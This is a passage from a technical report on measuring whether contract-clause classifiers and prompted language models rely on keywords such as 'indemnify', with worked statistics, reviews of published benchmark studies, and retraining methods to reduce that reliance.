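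McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 72² / 80 = 64.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The 3-point drop from rewording is much less certain. Suppose 10 indemnities go from right to wrong between the standard wording and the control, and 4 go from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic is then 36/14 = 2.6, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 6.6, so rewording alone may not lower the score.

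### How many clauses a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest drop the tester wants to detect and on how often the classifier gives different answers within a pair. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for tests at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size δ:

pairs needed = 7.85 × (share of pairs with different answers − δ²) / δ²

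| Drop to detect | Pairs with different answers | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30% | about 51 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 149 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 463 |
| 3 points | 7% | about 603 |

Two hundred pairs are more than enough to detect a drop of 36 points, but detecting the 3-point drop from rewording would take about three times as many. The tester has to estimate the middle column in advance and can reasonably base the estimate on a trial of about 30 sets.

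Tests that are too small miss real drops, and the significant drops they do find tend to be exaggerated (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*). Only an unusually large difference reaches significance in a small test, so a tester who reports only significant results will mostly report differences inflated by chance.

The formulas above also rely on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using with fewer than a few hundred data points. Suppose a rare category has only 30 pairs, and five go from right to wrong and none the other way. McNemar's statistic is 25/5 = 5, which is significant at the 5% level under the approximation. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way 6.25% of the time, so the exact test does not reach that level. The smallest result that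 would reach it is six changes, all in the same direction. Testers should use the exact test for small categories.

A tester who compares many categories needs to correct for results that arise by chance, as UNMASK does with its many patterns. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models' test results, can apply such a correction across all the comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report.

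### Several paraphrases of one clause

Suppose the 200 pairs had come from 50 indemnities, with four pairs written for each. The classifier's answers on the four pairs for an indemnity would tend to be alike, because those pairs concern the same promise, parties and kind of loss. The test would therefore provide less information than one with 200 pairs from 200 indemnities.

Kotawala corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. Here m is the number of pairs per indemnity, and ICC is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if the differences between paired answers are unrelated within an indemnity and 1 if they are identical. With m = 4 and an ICC of 0.6, the design effect is 2.8. The 200 pairs then give about as much precision as 71 independent pairs, and the interval around the 36-point drop widens from 29–43 to about 24–48.

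The correction can be large. Miller examined a set of mathematics questions, each written in many languages, which is similar to having several paraphrases of one clause. Accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same correction made it three times as large.

Resampling is a simple way to get the right interval without estimating the ICC:

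1. Draw 50 indemnities at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each indemnity drawn, take all four of its pairs.
3. Calculate the drop in recall.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual pairs would wrongly treat them as independent, so Kaplan, who had six paraphrases of each question, resampled whole questions. Indemnities in a clause test can also be related because they come from the same template, in which case the tester should resample templates.

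### Patterns and their readings

The percentages in this table are invented, and real results will be less tidy.

| Reading | Standard | Keyword replaced | Control | Keyword-free | Decoys flagged | Neither, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 95% | 8% | 94% | 6% | 88% | 2% |
| General weakness on unfamiliar wording | 95% | 91% | 60% | 56% | 8% | 3% |
| Over-flagging | 99% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 85% | 60% |
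| Longer list of synonyms learned | 95% | 93% | 92% | 55% | 50% | 3% |
| Robust recognition | 95% | 93% | 94% | 92% | 6% | 3% |

The result with 200 indemnities is closest to the pattern for a longer list of synonyms. It differs mainly in that the classifier finds only 65% of the keyword-replaced clauses, compared with 93% in the table, so it may have learned fewer synonyms. The classifier still depends heavily on "indemnify", since the share of clauses it finds is at least 30 percentage points lower without the word in either sentence structure.

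Recall on keyword-free paraphrases alone does not distinguish either of these from general weakness, since all three give 55% or 56%. Recall on the control paraphrases does, because it is 60% for general weakness and 92% for the other two. Over-flagging looks like robust recognition until the tester checks the clauses that are not indemnities.

The synonym pattern is the hardest to confirm. A classifier that accepts "compensate" and "reimburse" as well as "indemnify" will pass most of the keyword-replaced clauses, but so will one that recognises the rest of the standard sentence. To tell them apart, the tester can group the keyword-free paraphrases by the phrase that replaced "indemnify". Suppose the classifier finds 57 of the 60 that use "compensate" or "reimburse" but only 53 of the other 140. It has probably learned a longer list of words, because those 57 clauses also have unfamiliar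 structures. If it missed most of the 60, it would be more likely to depend on the standard sentence.

A small drop should also be reported with its interval. If scores on the control and the keyword-free paraphrase differ by 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7, the test has not ruled out a 7-point loss. When a test finds no change, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change it could have missed.

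### Why a high score does not prove understanding

A classifier that finds 196 of 200 keyword-free paraphrases can handle the kinds of rewording in the test, but it may still rely on a cue that the writers left in. If most of the paraphrases say "whatever it loses" and no decoy does, a classifier could identify those paraphrases by that phrase alone. One way to check for such cues is to train a word-count classifier on half of the sets and score it on the other half. If the word-count classifier separates the indemnities from the other clauses, any classifier that had learned the same words could do so too.

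The score can also depend on where the paraphrases come from. Srikanth and colleagues compared paraphrases written by people with paraphrases from two language models. On three of four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the generated ones, which also stayed closer to the original wording. A high score on generated paraphrases may therefore overstate how well a classifier will handle the wording of real contracts.

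A larger test fixes neither problem. Kotawala notes that a benchmark can have enough items for a reliable comparison and still fail to measure what it is meant to measure.

### Why confidence scores do not reveal the problem

Many classifiers give a probability with each label. A firm can use these probabilities to send uncertain cases to a lawyer, but this will catch missed indemnities only if the classifier is uncertain about the clauses it misses.

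A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

The one-word rule can be perfectly calibrated. In the invented corpus of 10,000 clauses, 91.3% of the clauses with "indemnify" and 0.6% of those without it are indemnities. A classifier that assigned those two probabilities based on whether the word was present would have an ECE of 0 on that corpus. It would also give each keyword-free paraphrase a 99.4% probability of not being an indemnity, so none of them would reach the lawyer.

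In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) found something similar in real models. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and three related models on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that contributed most to it were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label.

| Dataset | Predictions relying on shortcuts | ECE |
|---|---|---|
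| News topics | 92–97% | 0.01 |
| Hate speech | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 |

The models relied on such words about equally often in both tasks, but their calibration was excellent on news topics and terrible on hate speech. Bihani and Rayz explain that the words usually led to the right answer in the first task and often to the wrong one in the second. ECE therefore reflects whether a shortcut works on the test data, and "indemnify" works very well on an in-distribution test set of contracts.

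They also claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their own figures are mixed. On a dataset of questions, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut predictions and by far the worst calibration. The shares are also uncertain because they come from integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which did badly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' test. The measure would also count "indemnify" as a shortcut in every standard indemnity where the word mattered to the prediction, even though it is good evidence there. Even if their claim is wrong, the one-word rule is enough to rule out ECE as a way to detect keyword reliance.

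### Weighting the result for a firm's own contracts

The test has as many keyword-free paraphrases as standard clauses, and few collections of contracts do. To estimate recall on its own contracts, a firm multiplies the recall for each version by the share of its indemnities worded that way, and adds up the results:

expected recall = Σ (share of indemnities worded that way × recall on that version)

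In the simplest case, all the firm's indemnities resemble either the standard wording (95%) or the keyword-free paraphrases (56%).

| Indemnities without the keyword | Expected recall | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 56% = 93% | about 70 |
| 30% | 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 56% = 83% | about 167 |

The same classifier may therefore be acceptable for one firm and not for another.

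To estimate the shares, a lawyer has to read a random sample of the firm's contracts in full, because no search reliably finds clauses that lack the keyword. Suppose the lawyer finds 120 indemnities and 18 of them, or 15%, lack the keyword. The true share is probably between 9% and 21%, which puts expected recall between 87% and 91%. The real uncertainty is greater because recall is also an estimate and indemnities in the same contract tend to share a drafter.

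Srikanth and colleagues made a similar adjustment. They had deliberately included many problems that RoBERTa found difficult, so they weighted the results to match the original test set. On one task, the weighting raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the paraphrases from 56% to 82%.

The false-alarm rate needs weighting too. The invented corpus of 10,000 clauses has 90 that mention indemnification but aren't indemnities. If the classifier flags 45% of them, as it did in the test, a lawyer has about 40 extra clauses to read and dismiss, a minor problem compared with missing 70 indemnities.

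## Testing language models that classify clauses from a prompt

A tester can give a prompted language model the same paraphrases, controls and decoys as a trained classifier and score its answers the same way. The results may be quite different, because nobody has trained the model on labelled clauses in which the word "indemnify" nearly always indicates the correct label.

A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of general text, which probably includes statutes, consumer contracts and web pages that explain indemnities in plain words. That text contains many variations of promises like "will pay whatever Customer loses", while the labelled clauses used to train a classifier may include that wording once, if at all. Because the language model doesn't need a labelled example of each variation, it will probably miss fewer paraphrases that omit the keywords.

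A language model that classifies clauses from a prompt has learned from standard contracts, where certain words, headings and terms go together, so it may label a clause by what clauses with similar wording or headings usually say. The prompt can also supply a keyword. If it asks "Is this an indemnity clause?", the model can look for words like "indemnity" in the clause. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 results for Llama models don't settle whether prompted models do this, because they fine-tuned those models on the planted words.

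Several contract studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to keyword reliance, but none tests whether a model still recognises a clause without its trigger words.

### Missed clauses in whole contracts

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models miss a relevant clause. It used the test portion of CUAD, a set of commercial contracts from US securities filings that law students labelled under lawyers' supervision. A model received a whole contract and a question about one of 41 clause categories, and had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". There were 4,128 questions about 102 contracts, and about 30% of the questions had a relevant clause.

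The study covers 19 systems from mid-2025 or earlier, some of which are the same model run in different settings. The last column below shows how often the model wrongly answered that there was no relevant clause, as a share of the questions that had one.

| Model | F1 | Wrong "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
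| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.497 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.530 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed (AWQ) | 0.475 | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.0% |

The last column, which would worry a buyer's lawyers most, is misleading without F1. Gemma 3 4B never wrongly reported a clause as missing, yet it had one of the worst F1 scores. A model that always copied out something would also get 0%. F1 has a different weakness here, because a model that found the right clause but left out half a sentence of the labelled passage would get no credit.

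Liu and colleagues suggest that the wrong "no related clause" answers come from "laziness" or low confidence. Their figures do not show whether the missed clauses had unusual wording. Since CUAD is public, researchers could easily check this by sorting those clauses by whether they contain the category's usual trigger words.

Scores also varied greatly between categories. GPT-4.1 mini's F1 was around 0.9 for governing law and close to zero for uncapped liability. Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps to rare or complicated clauses. The wording of the question may be another cause. The question is whether a party's liability is "uncapped", but contracts often produce that result through an exception, such as "The limits in Section 8 do not apply to amounts payable under Section 9". A model could easily miss that sentence because it doesn't say that liability is unlimited. This is only a guess,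 but rewording the question would test it. Indemnity is not among the 41 categories, so the study gives no direct figure for this report's main example.

### Altered contracts

A model that relies on what contracts usually say should tend to overlook altered terms. *Better Call CLAUSE* tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on original and altered contracts. The simplest task was to answer yes or no to whether a contract contained any discrepancies.

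GPT-4o-mini detected only 47% to 62% of the altered CUAD contracts, depending on the type of alteration. Its other scores make it doubtful that the cause was a failure to read closely. For alterations that made a clause legally ambiguous, its recall was 47.6%, precision 36.4% and accuracy 32.9%, which implies that about half the contracts were altered and that it flagged around 80% of the unaltered ones. Relying on familiar wording would not make a model flag the originals more often than the altered versions, so something about the task or the prompt may be responsible.

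Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 91.8% of the same altered contracts, but its precision was only 48.7%. By the same calculation, it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts. Some of those flags may have been correct, because real contracts contain ambiguities that nobody planted. High recall in this study therefore doesn't show that a model can detect changes, and low accuracy is poor evidence that it misses them. A test that uses keyword-free paraphrases but no decoys could be just as misleading.

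The models also had to explain the discrepancies they found. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash (itself one of the four models tested) rated these explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. A tester should score a model's label rather than take a clear explanation as a sign that the model has understood the clause.

### Predicting a term the model cannot see

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, provide better evidence about expectations, and on newer models. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. They took three real contracts from US court files, hid one term in each, and wrote a dispute that depended on the hidden term. In one, a musician cancels a show after an injury, and the question is whether the agency that arranged it still gets its commission. (The hidden clause said yes, unless the agency's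 gross negligence caused the cancellation.)

The models chose the right answer from four options 88% of the time, compared with 59% for practising lawyers and 55% for members of the public. Arbel and Hoffman then changed the models' input.

| Material given to the models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The contract with one term hidden | 88% |
| The contract redrafted to favour the other side | 60% |
| Only the contract's title | 68% |

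Without the contract, the models still scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so they could often work out a term from the title, the dispute and the answer options. In two of the three disputes, withholding the contract did not lower accuracy. In the third, the musician's case, the deal was less typical and accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract.

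The 60% score for redrafted contracts is harder to interpret because it depends on which answer counts as correct. If the original answer is still correct, the models gave it 60% of the time, less often than before the text changed. If the correct answer changed with the contract, the models failed to follow the new text 40% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman see the fall as evidence that predictions follow the text, which fits the first interpretation. Under either interpretation, the text affected the answers without fully determining them.

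A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. The six models predicted hidden clauses in 119 recent contracts from securities filings with 87% accuracy. Another model sorted the clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. The six models' accuracy was 93.6% for clauses that did and 59.8% for those that didn't. The sorting is approximate because no expert checked it, but the gap is large. By type of contract or provision, accuracy ranged from 98% for promissory notes to 61% for indemnification.

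All six models got the same five contracts wrong. Each contract had a clause that reversed a convention. One licence, for example, let the licensee sublicense to anyone without the licensor's consent. A firm that accepted the majority answer from several models would still make errors like these, because the models tend to make the same ones.

Classifying a clause is easier than predicting a hidden term, because the model can see the clause. Someone predicting a hidden term should use expectations, so these figures do not estimate how many paraphrased indemnities a model would miss. They do suggest a useful decoy with standard wording and an unusual effect, such as "Supplier shall indemnify and hold harmless Customer from losses caused by Supplier's breach of this Agreement." This looks like an ordinary indemnity, but the specification used earlier excludes promises to pay only for one's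 own breach. A model that labels it an indemnity may be following the usual meaning of the phrase instead of the specification.

### Rewording questions on general benchmarks

Researchers have tested rewording more directly outside contract law, using multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge and logic. Their results are a rough guide to how much variation to expect.

Lunardi and colleagues asked 34 models each question in its original form and in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. On average, between 15% and 30% of the questions in a benchmark received more than one answer from the same model. Six of the models had nearly identical scores at the level of guessing, as if they always picked the same option, so the average probably understates how often models that can do the task change their answers. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better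 on the original wording than they typically did on the paraphrases, and one did worse. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones changed their answers less. The strongest models tested were Mistral Large, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B variants, which are now old.

Choi built RoParQ from questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered inconsistently when they were reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every candidate question, and Llama answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three versions. This selected 24% of the general-knowledge questions and 39% of the mathematical ones.

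Choi chose RoParQ's questions for their effect on Llama 3.1 8B, so the dataset cannot show how often models fail on paraphrases in general. It can be used to compare models, though not quite fairly, because Llama 3.1 8B is one of the models compared and another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a third of the wordings. Choi's consistency score is the logarithm of an average standard deviation, which can be converted back into percentage points. Across the three versions of a general-knowledge question, the standard deviation in accuracy averaged 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 for Llama 3.1 70B and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

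*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two newer commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum. GPT-4o reworded questions in three ways, by changing words, by changing sentence structure, and freely. The table gives the drop in accuracy for the most damaging of the three, averaged over six benchmarks, and the same figure for typos, spacing errors and similar changes.

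| Model | Drop from paraphrasing (points) | Drop from typos and similar changes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |

Apart from GPT-5, these models performed well on paraphrases. This result makes it less likely that a recent model would fail on a clause merely because the sentence is unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence about how models handle clauses whose usual keywords are missing, because few of these questions depend on a single word the way a standard indemnity depends on "indemnify".

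The small drops may also make the models look more robust to paraphrasing than they are. Romanou and colleagues warn that a language model may make a question easier by rewording it in more standard language. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this, since no type of paraphrase lowered its average score and the best raised it by about 3 points.

The same thing could happen in a clause test. A language model asked to remove "indemnify" from a dense clause may also make the sentence clearer. If losing the keyword lowers recall by 10 points and the clearer wording raises it by 8, recall on the paraphrase will be only 2 points lower than on the original. Comparing the paraphrase with a control that adds the keyword back to the clearer sentence avoids this problem. Paraphrases written by lawyers are a useful second check.

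### Rewording the instruction

These studies changed the question and kept the instruction the same. The equivalent test for a clause classifier is to reword the clause and keep the category description the same. Rewording the description is a separate experiment, which shows whether a different description of the same category produces the same labels.

Evidence on whether the wording of instructions affects results is mixed. Lunardi and colleagues noticed no change when they rephrased their instructions, but they did not test this systematically. In another experiment with 145 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked in separate sessions whether one party should win a dispute and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, adding one worked example to the instruction reduced the share of alterations that models missed but increased false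 flags.

In *Prompt-Level Distillation*, Badhe and Shah (2026) improved results on ContractNLI, a contract task, by changing the instruction. Gemini 3 Flash's macro F1 rose from 0.77 with a plain instruction to 0.86 with a new one, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.67 to 0.83.

The gain probably came from the explicit rules in the new instruction rather than from better phrasing. Badhe and Shah had Gemini models derive those rules from thousands of labelled examples. TextGrad, an automatic method for improving prompts, left Gemini 3 Flash at 0.76.

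A prompt built this way can also reintroduce keyword reliance. If the labelled examples use standard wording, the rules derived from them may amount to "label the clause an indemnity if a party agrees to indemnify another". Badhe and Shah group similar rules and discard those that resemble few others, so a rule learned from one unusually worded clause could be lost. A later step that revises the rules after errors might restore it, but only if the training set has enough such clauses to produce errors. A tester should therefore treat a model with such a prompt as partly trained on labelled clauses, even though its weights have not changed.

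### Varying the category description

The description in the prompt needs as much care as the clauses because it can contain the same keywords. In ContractEval, the question for termination for convenience is whether a party can "terminate this contract without cause". A keyword-free paraphrase has to avoid both "terminate" and "without cause". "Can a party end this contract whenever it likes by giving notice?" means nearly the same thing and uses neither.

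To find out whether the description is causing errors, the tester runs every clause with several descriptions and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. These results are invented:

| Description of the category | Control paraphrases flagged | Keyword-free paraphrases flagged | Decoys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name: "an indemnity clause" | 97% | 80% | 34% |
| The name and the effect | 97% | 91% | 18% |
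| The effect only: "a promise to bear another party's loss if a stated event happens" | 95% | 93% | 7% |

Removing the name from the prompt shrinks the gap between the control and the keyword-free paraphrase from 17 points to 2. Most of the keyword reliance here therefore comes from the instruction, and the firm can remove it by rewriting one sentence. If the gap had stayed near 17 points with all three descriptions, the reliance would probably have come from the model itself. If all three columns had risen or fallen together, the new description would mainly have made the model more or less likely to say yes.

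The tester should use clauses outside the test set to choose how the prompt describes the clause type. Trying ten descriptions on the test set and reporting the best result would overstate how well the model does on new contracts. If the firm's lawyers will write their own prompts, the range of results across descriptions matters more than the best result. The tester should also check any worked examples in the prompt, because three indemnities that all contain "indemnify" may lead the model to rely on that word.

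### Repeating runs and fixing the settings

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero reduces this variation, but some reasoning models do not accept the setting. Suppose a model labels a certain kind of clause correctly in 90% of runs. Two runs on identical text will then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If a tester runs each control and its keyword-free paraphrase once, and 18% of the pairs disagree, the test may have measured only this randomness. Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once on each version of a question, and they acknowledge this limitation.

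Running every clause five times lets the tester compare disagreement between versions with disagreement between runs of the same version. The extra runs do not count as extra clauses, so the tester averages the five results for each clause before calculating the drop and its interval, and the sample size stays at 200 pairs. A majority vote over the five runs would be misleading if the firm will run the model only once per clause.

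The test has to use the settings that the firm will use. In ContractEval, Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.530 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 0.540 with it on. In the most heavily compressed version, which needs a quarter of the memory, switching reasoning on cut F1 from 0.475 to 0.187. A result for "Qwen3 8B" is therefore hard to interpret without the compression and reasoning settings. Providers also update their models, so a tester should record the exact version and the test date, and repeat the test when the version changes.

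### Checking for memorised contracts

CUAD and LEDGAR come from public securities filings, and their labels are public too, so a language model may have seen the clauses and even the right answers during training. Lunardi and colleagues suspected something similar in their benchmarks. Paraphrasing tended to lower the scores of more models on older benchmarks, which have had longer to get into training data. But there were only six benchmarks, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

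Memorisation can look like keyword reliance. A model that remembers a published clause will label the original correctly but may fail on any new version, with or without the keyword. Comparing the original with the keyword-free paraphrase would therefore mix the two problems. Comparing the control with the keyword-free paraphrase is a good safeguard, because both are new text.

Another way to check for memorisation is to test a model on contracts that became public after its training ended. Arbel and Hoffman used the published training cutoff of August 2025 for GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 112 of their 119 contracts were filed later. Accuracy on those contracts was 91.1% and 88.4% respectively, matching each model's overall rate, so memorised documents cannot explain the results. New contracts often copy old templates, though, so a model may still be familiar with their wording.

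When a model is given a whole contract, other sections can also reveal the answer. If a tester replaces the indemnity in Section 9 with a keyword-free paraphrase, Section 12 may still refer to "the indemnity in Section 9". Arbel and Hoffman's musician contract had a similar problem, because another section stated that cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Testers therefore have to search the whole contract for the barred words and change the cross-references in the keyword-free version, but leave them in the control.

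## Retraining the classifier and testing it again

In the invented test, the classifier missed 88 of 200 keyword-free paraphrases and flagged 90 of 200 decoys. Its training contracts contained few clauses of either kind, so the most direct remedy is to write more and add them. A developer can also give the existing ones more weight in training, hide the keyword during training, or keep the classifier and change how the firm uses it. No one appears to have compared these methods on contract clauses, so the evidence comes from tests on reviews, comments and sentence pairs.

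### Adding rewritten clauses

Counterfactually augmented data uses the same small, label-changing edits as contrast sets, but for training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers turn favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa. In the original reviews, "romantic" was associated with favourable verdicts and "horror" with unfavourable ones. The workers had no reason to change such words, so the words no longer predicted the verdict in the original and edited reviews together.

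The table gives accuracy for two training sets of the same size. The SVM (support vector machine) uses TF-IDF.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited | BERT, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

BERT gained 9 points on edited reviews and lost 1.7 on original ones. It also gained 5 points on Amazon product reviews, which is better evidence that it learned something general, because nobody had edited those reviews.

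Edits of this kind produce decoys but not keyword-free paraphrases, so the developer has to write those as well.

The edits also need variety. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) describes a sentence pair in which changing "eating" to "drinking" turns a statement that follows into a contradiction. Only the verb changes, so a model trained on such pairs learns to check the verb and may overlook a change from "two children" to "three children". A clause classifier whose added decoys all contain "not" could likewise learn to look for "not". When Joshi and He kept the training set the same size but included more kinds of edit, RoBERTa became more accurate on a different inference dataset. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of reviews, which in some settings improved sentiment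 classifiers more than edits made by hand.

### Giving less weight to clauses that the keyword explains

Du and colleagues' method, Less-Learn-Shortcut, needs no new examples. It reduces the influence of training examples that contain words closely tied to one label:

weight = 1 − β × (b − b_min) / (b_max − b_min)

Here b is the average strength of those ties in the example, plus a small amount for frequent words, and β sets how far the weight can fall. If β is 0.8, the example with the strongest ties counts one-fifth as much as an example with no such words.

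The gains were small. On a Chinese question-matching task, Du and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 68.0% to 69.2% on a deliberately difficult test and from 87.2% to 87.9% on the ordinary one. The method made almost no difference on MNLI, where only 0.25% of the training examples contained a listed word.

If the formula were applied unchanged to contracts, it would lower the weight of every example that contains a listed word, whatever its label, so decoys would lose influence along with standard indemnities. A developer should instead reduce the weight only where the keyword points to the right category.

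### Balancing the keyword and the category

Balancing divides the training clauses into groups by keyword and category and gives each group equal influence. The simplest way to do this in the invented corpus of 10,000 clauses is to cut every group to the size of the smallest.

| | Original corpus | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnities with "indemnify" | 950 | 50 |
| Indemnities without it | 50 | 50 |
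| Other clauses with it | 90 | 50 |
| Other clauses without it | 8,910 | 50 |
| Indemnities among clauses with the word | 91.3% | 50% |
| Indemnities among clauses without it | 0.6% | 50% |

The keyword alone no longer predicts the category, but the balanced sample leaves out 98% of the data. *When More is Less* (2023), which combined patient data from two hospitals, found that balancing often helped but sometimes failed, and that it helped more consistently when the comparison accounted for the lost data. Weighting the groups equally keeps every clause, but each of the 50 keyword-free indemnities then counts as much as 178 ordinary clauses, so one wrong label among them could noticeably distort the training.

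Retraining also should not aim to remove the keyword's predictive value completely, because the word is real evidence and ignoring it would reduce accuracy on standard clauses. Neural models can still learn from a balanced sample that "indemnify" matters after "shall" but not in a cross-reference, while a single-word classifier cannot represent that difference.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested a more drastic method, which erases the suspected patterns from a model's internal representation. It lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by about 15 points. The erased patterns included negation, which is often also real evidence.

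A better target is the most varied contracts the firm expects to meet. If up to 30% of their indemnities might lack the keyword, giving each of the 50 keyword-free examples a weight of about 8 produces that share in the training data. Clauses with "indemnify" are still indemnities 91.3% of the time, so the classifier can keep using the word.

### Training for the worst group

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains a model to minimise its error on the group where that error is highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to BERT on MNLI, dividing the sentence pairs into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, resembles decoys because the second sentence contained a negation word but still followed from the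 first.

| BERT on MNLI | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, to completion | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to completion | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO barely helped when BERT was trained to completion, because by then it had fitted almost every training example and no group had much error left to reduce. Stopping early made the method useful but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. A clause classifier trained on only 50 keyword-free indemnities could memorise them just as easily.

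Deep feature reweighting takes less computation because it keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on a small balanced set. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network had learned what the birds looked like but gave the background too much weight, which is why refitting the last layer can work. The balanced set has to consist of examples that the network did not train on, since reusing training examples gave worse results.

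A clause classifier may not have learned to recognise an indemnity by its meaning, the equivalent of the bird. If its training contracts contained hardly any indemnities worded without the usual keywords, the last layer may have no suitable features to reweight. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by using features from every layer.

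The 2026 comparison in UNMASK found no method that was best on both of its main tasks. Refitting the last layer worked best on toxic comments, but on inference it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained BERT alongside a weak model given only the suspected patterns. For all eight identity groups, using UNMASK's patterns instead of a simple word list raised accuracy on harmless comments but lowered it on toxic ones. Similarly, a clause classifier retrained to rely less on "indemnify" may flag fewer decoys but miss more indemnities, and the missed indemnities matter more to a buyer's lawyers.

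### Can balancing ever be complete?

Balancing single words across labels does not balance combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* gives an example with four training texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the single words are balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn, because every pair would appear equally often with both labels.

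A contract classifier trained on clauses balanced for "indemnify" could rely on "losses arising from third-party claims" instead. Balancing may therefore not remove every shortcut, but the paper accepts that it removes some and can improve performance on new data. Some word combinations, such as "shall indemnify Customer", are worth learning. The developer can look for harmful ones by repeating the trigger-word search on the retrained model.

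### Hiding the keyword

Masking replaces "indemnify" with a blank in some training clauses, so the classifier has to use the rest of the wording. In the earlier hypothetical training set of 200 clauses, a clause with "losses" but no keyword got a probability of 13%. Deleting the keyword from every training clause raised that to 75%. Masking it at random in half of the clauses that contain it would give about 61%, and the classifier could still learn from the word in the other half.

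If only clauses with "indemnify" contain a blank, the classifier learns to rely on the blank instead, so the developer has to mask random words in other clauses too. Masking also doesn't teach the classifier to handle unfamiliar drafting, because "Supplier shall ___ and hold harmless Customer" is still standard wording.

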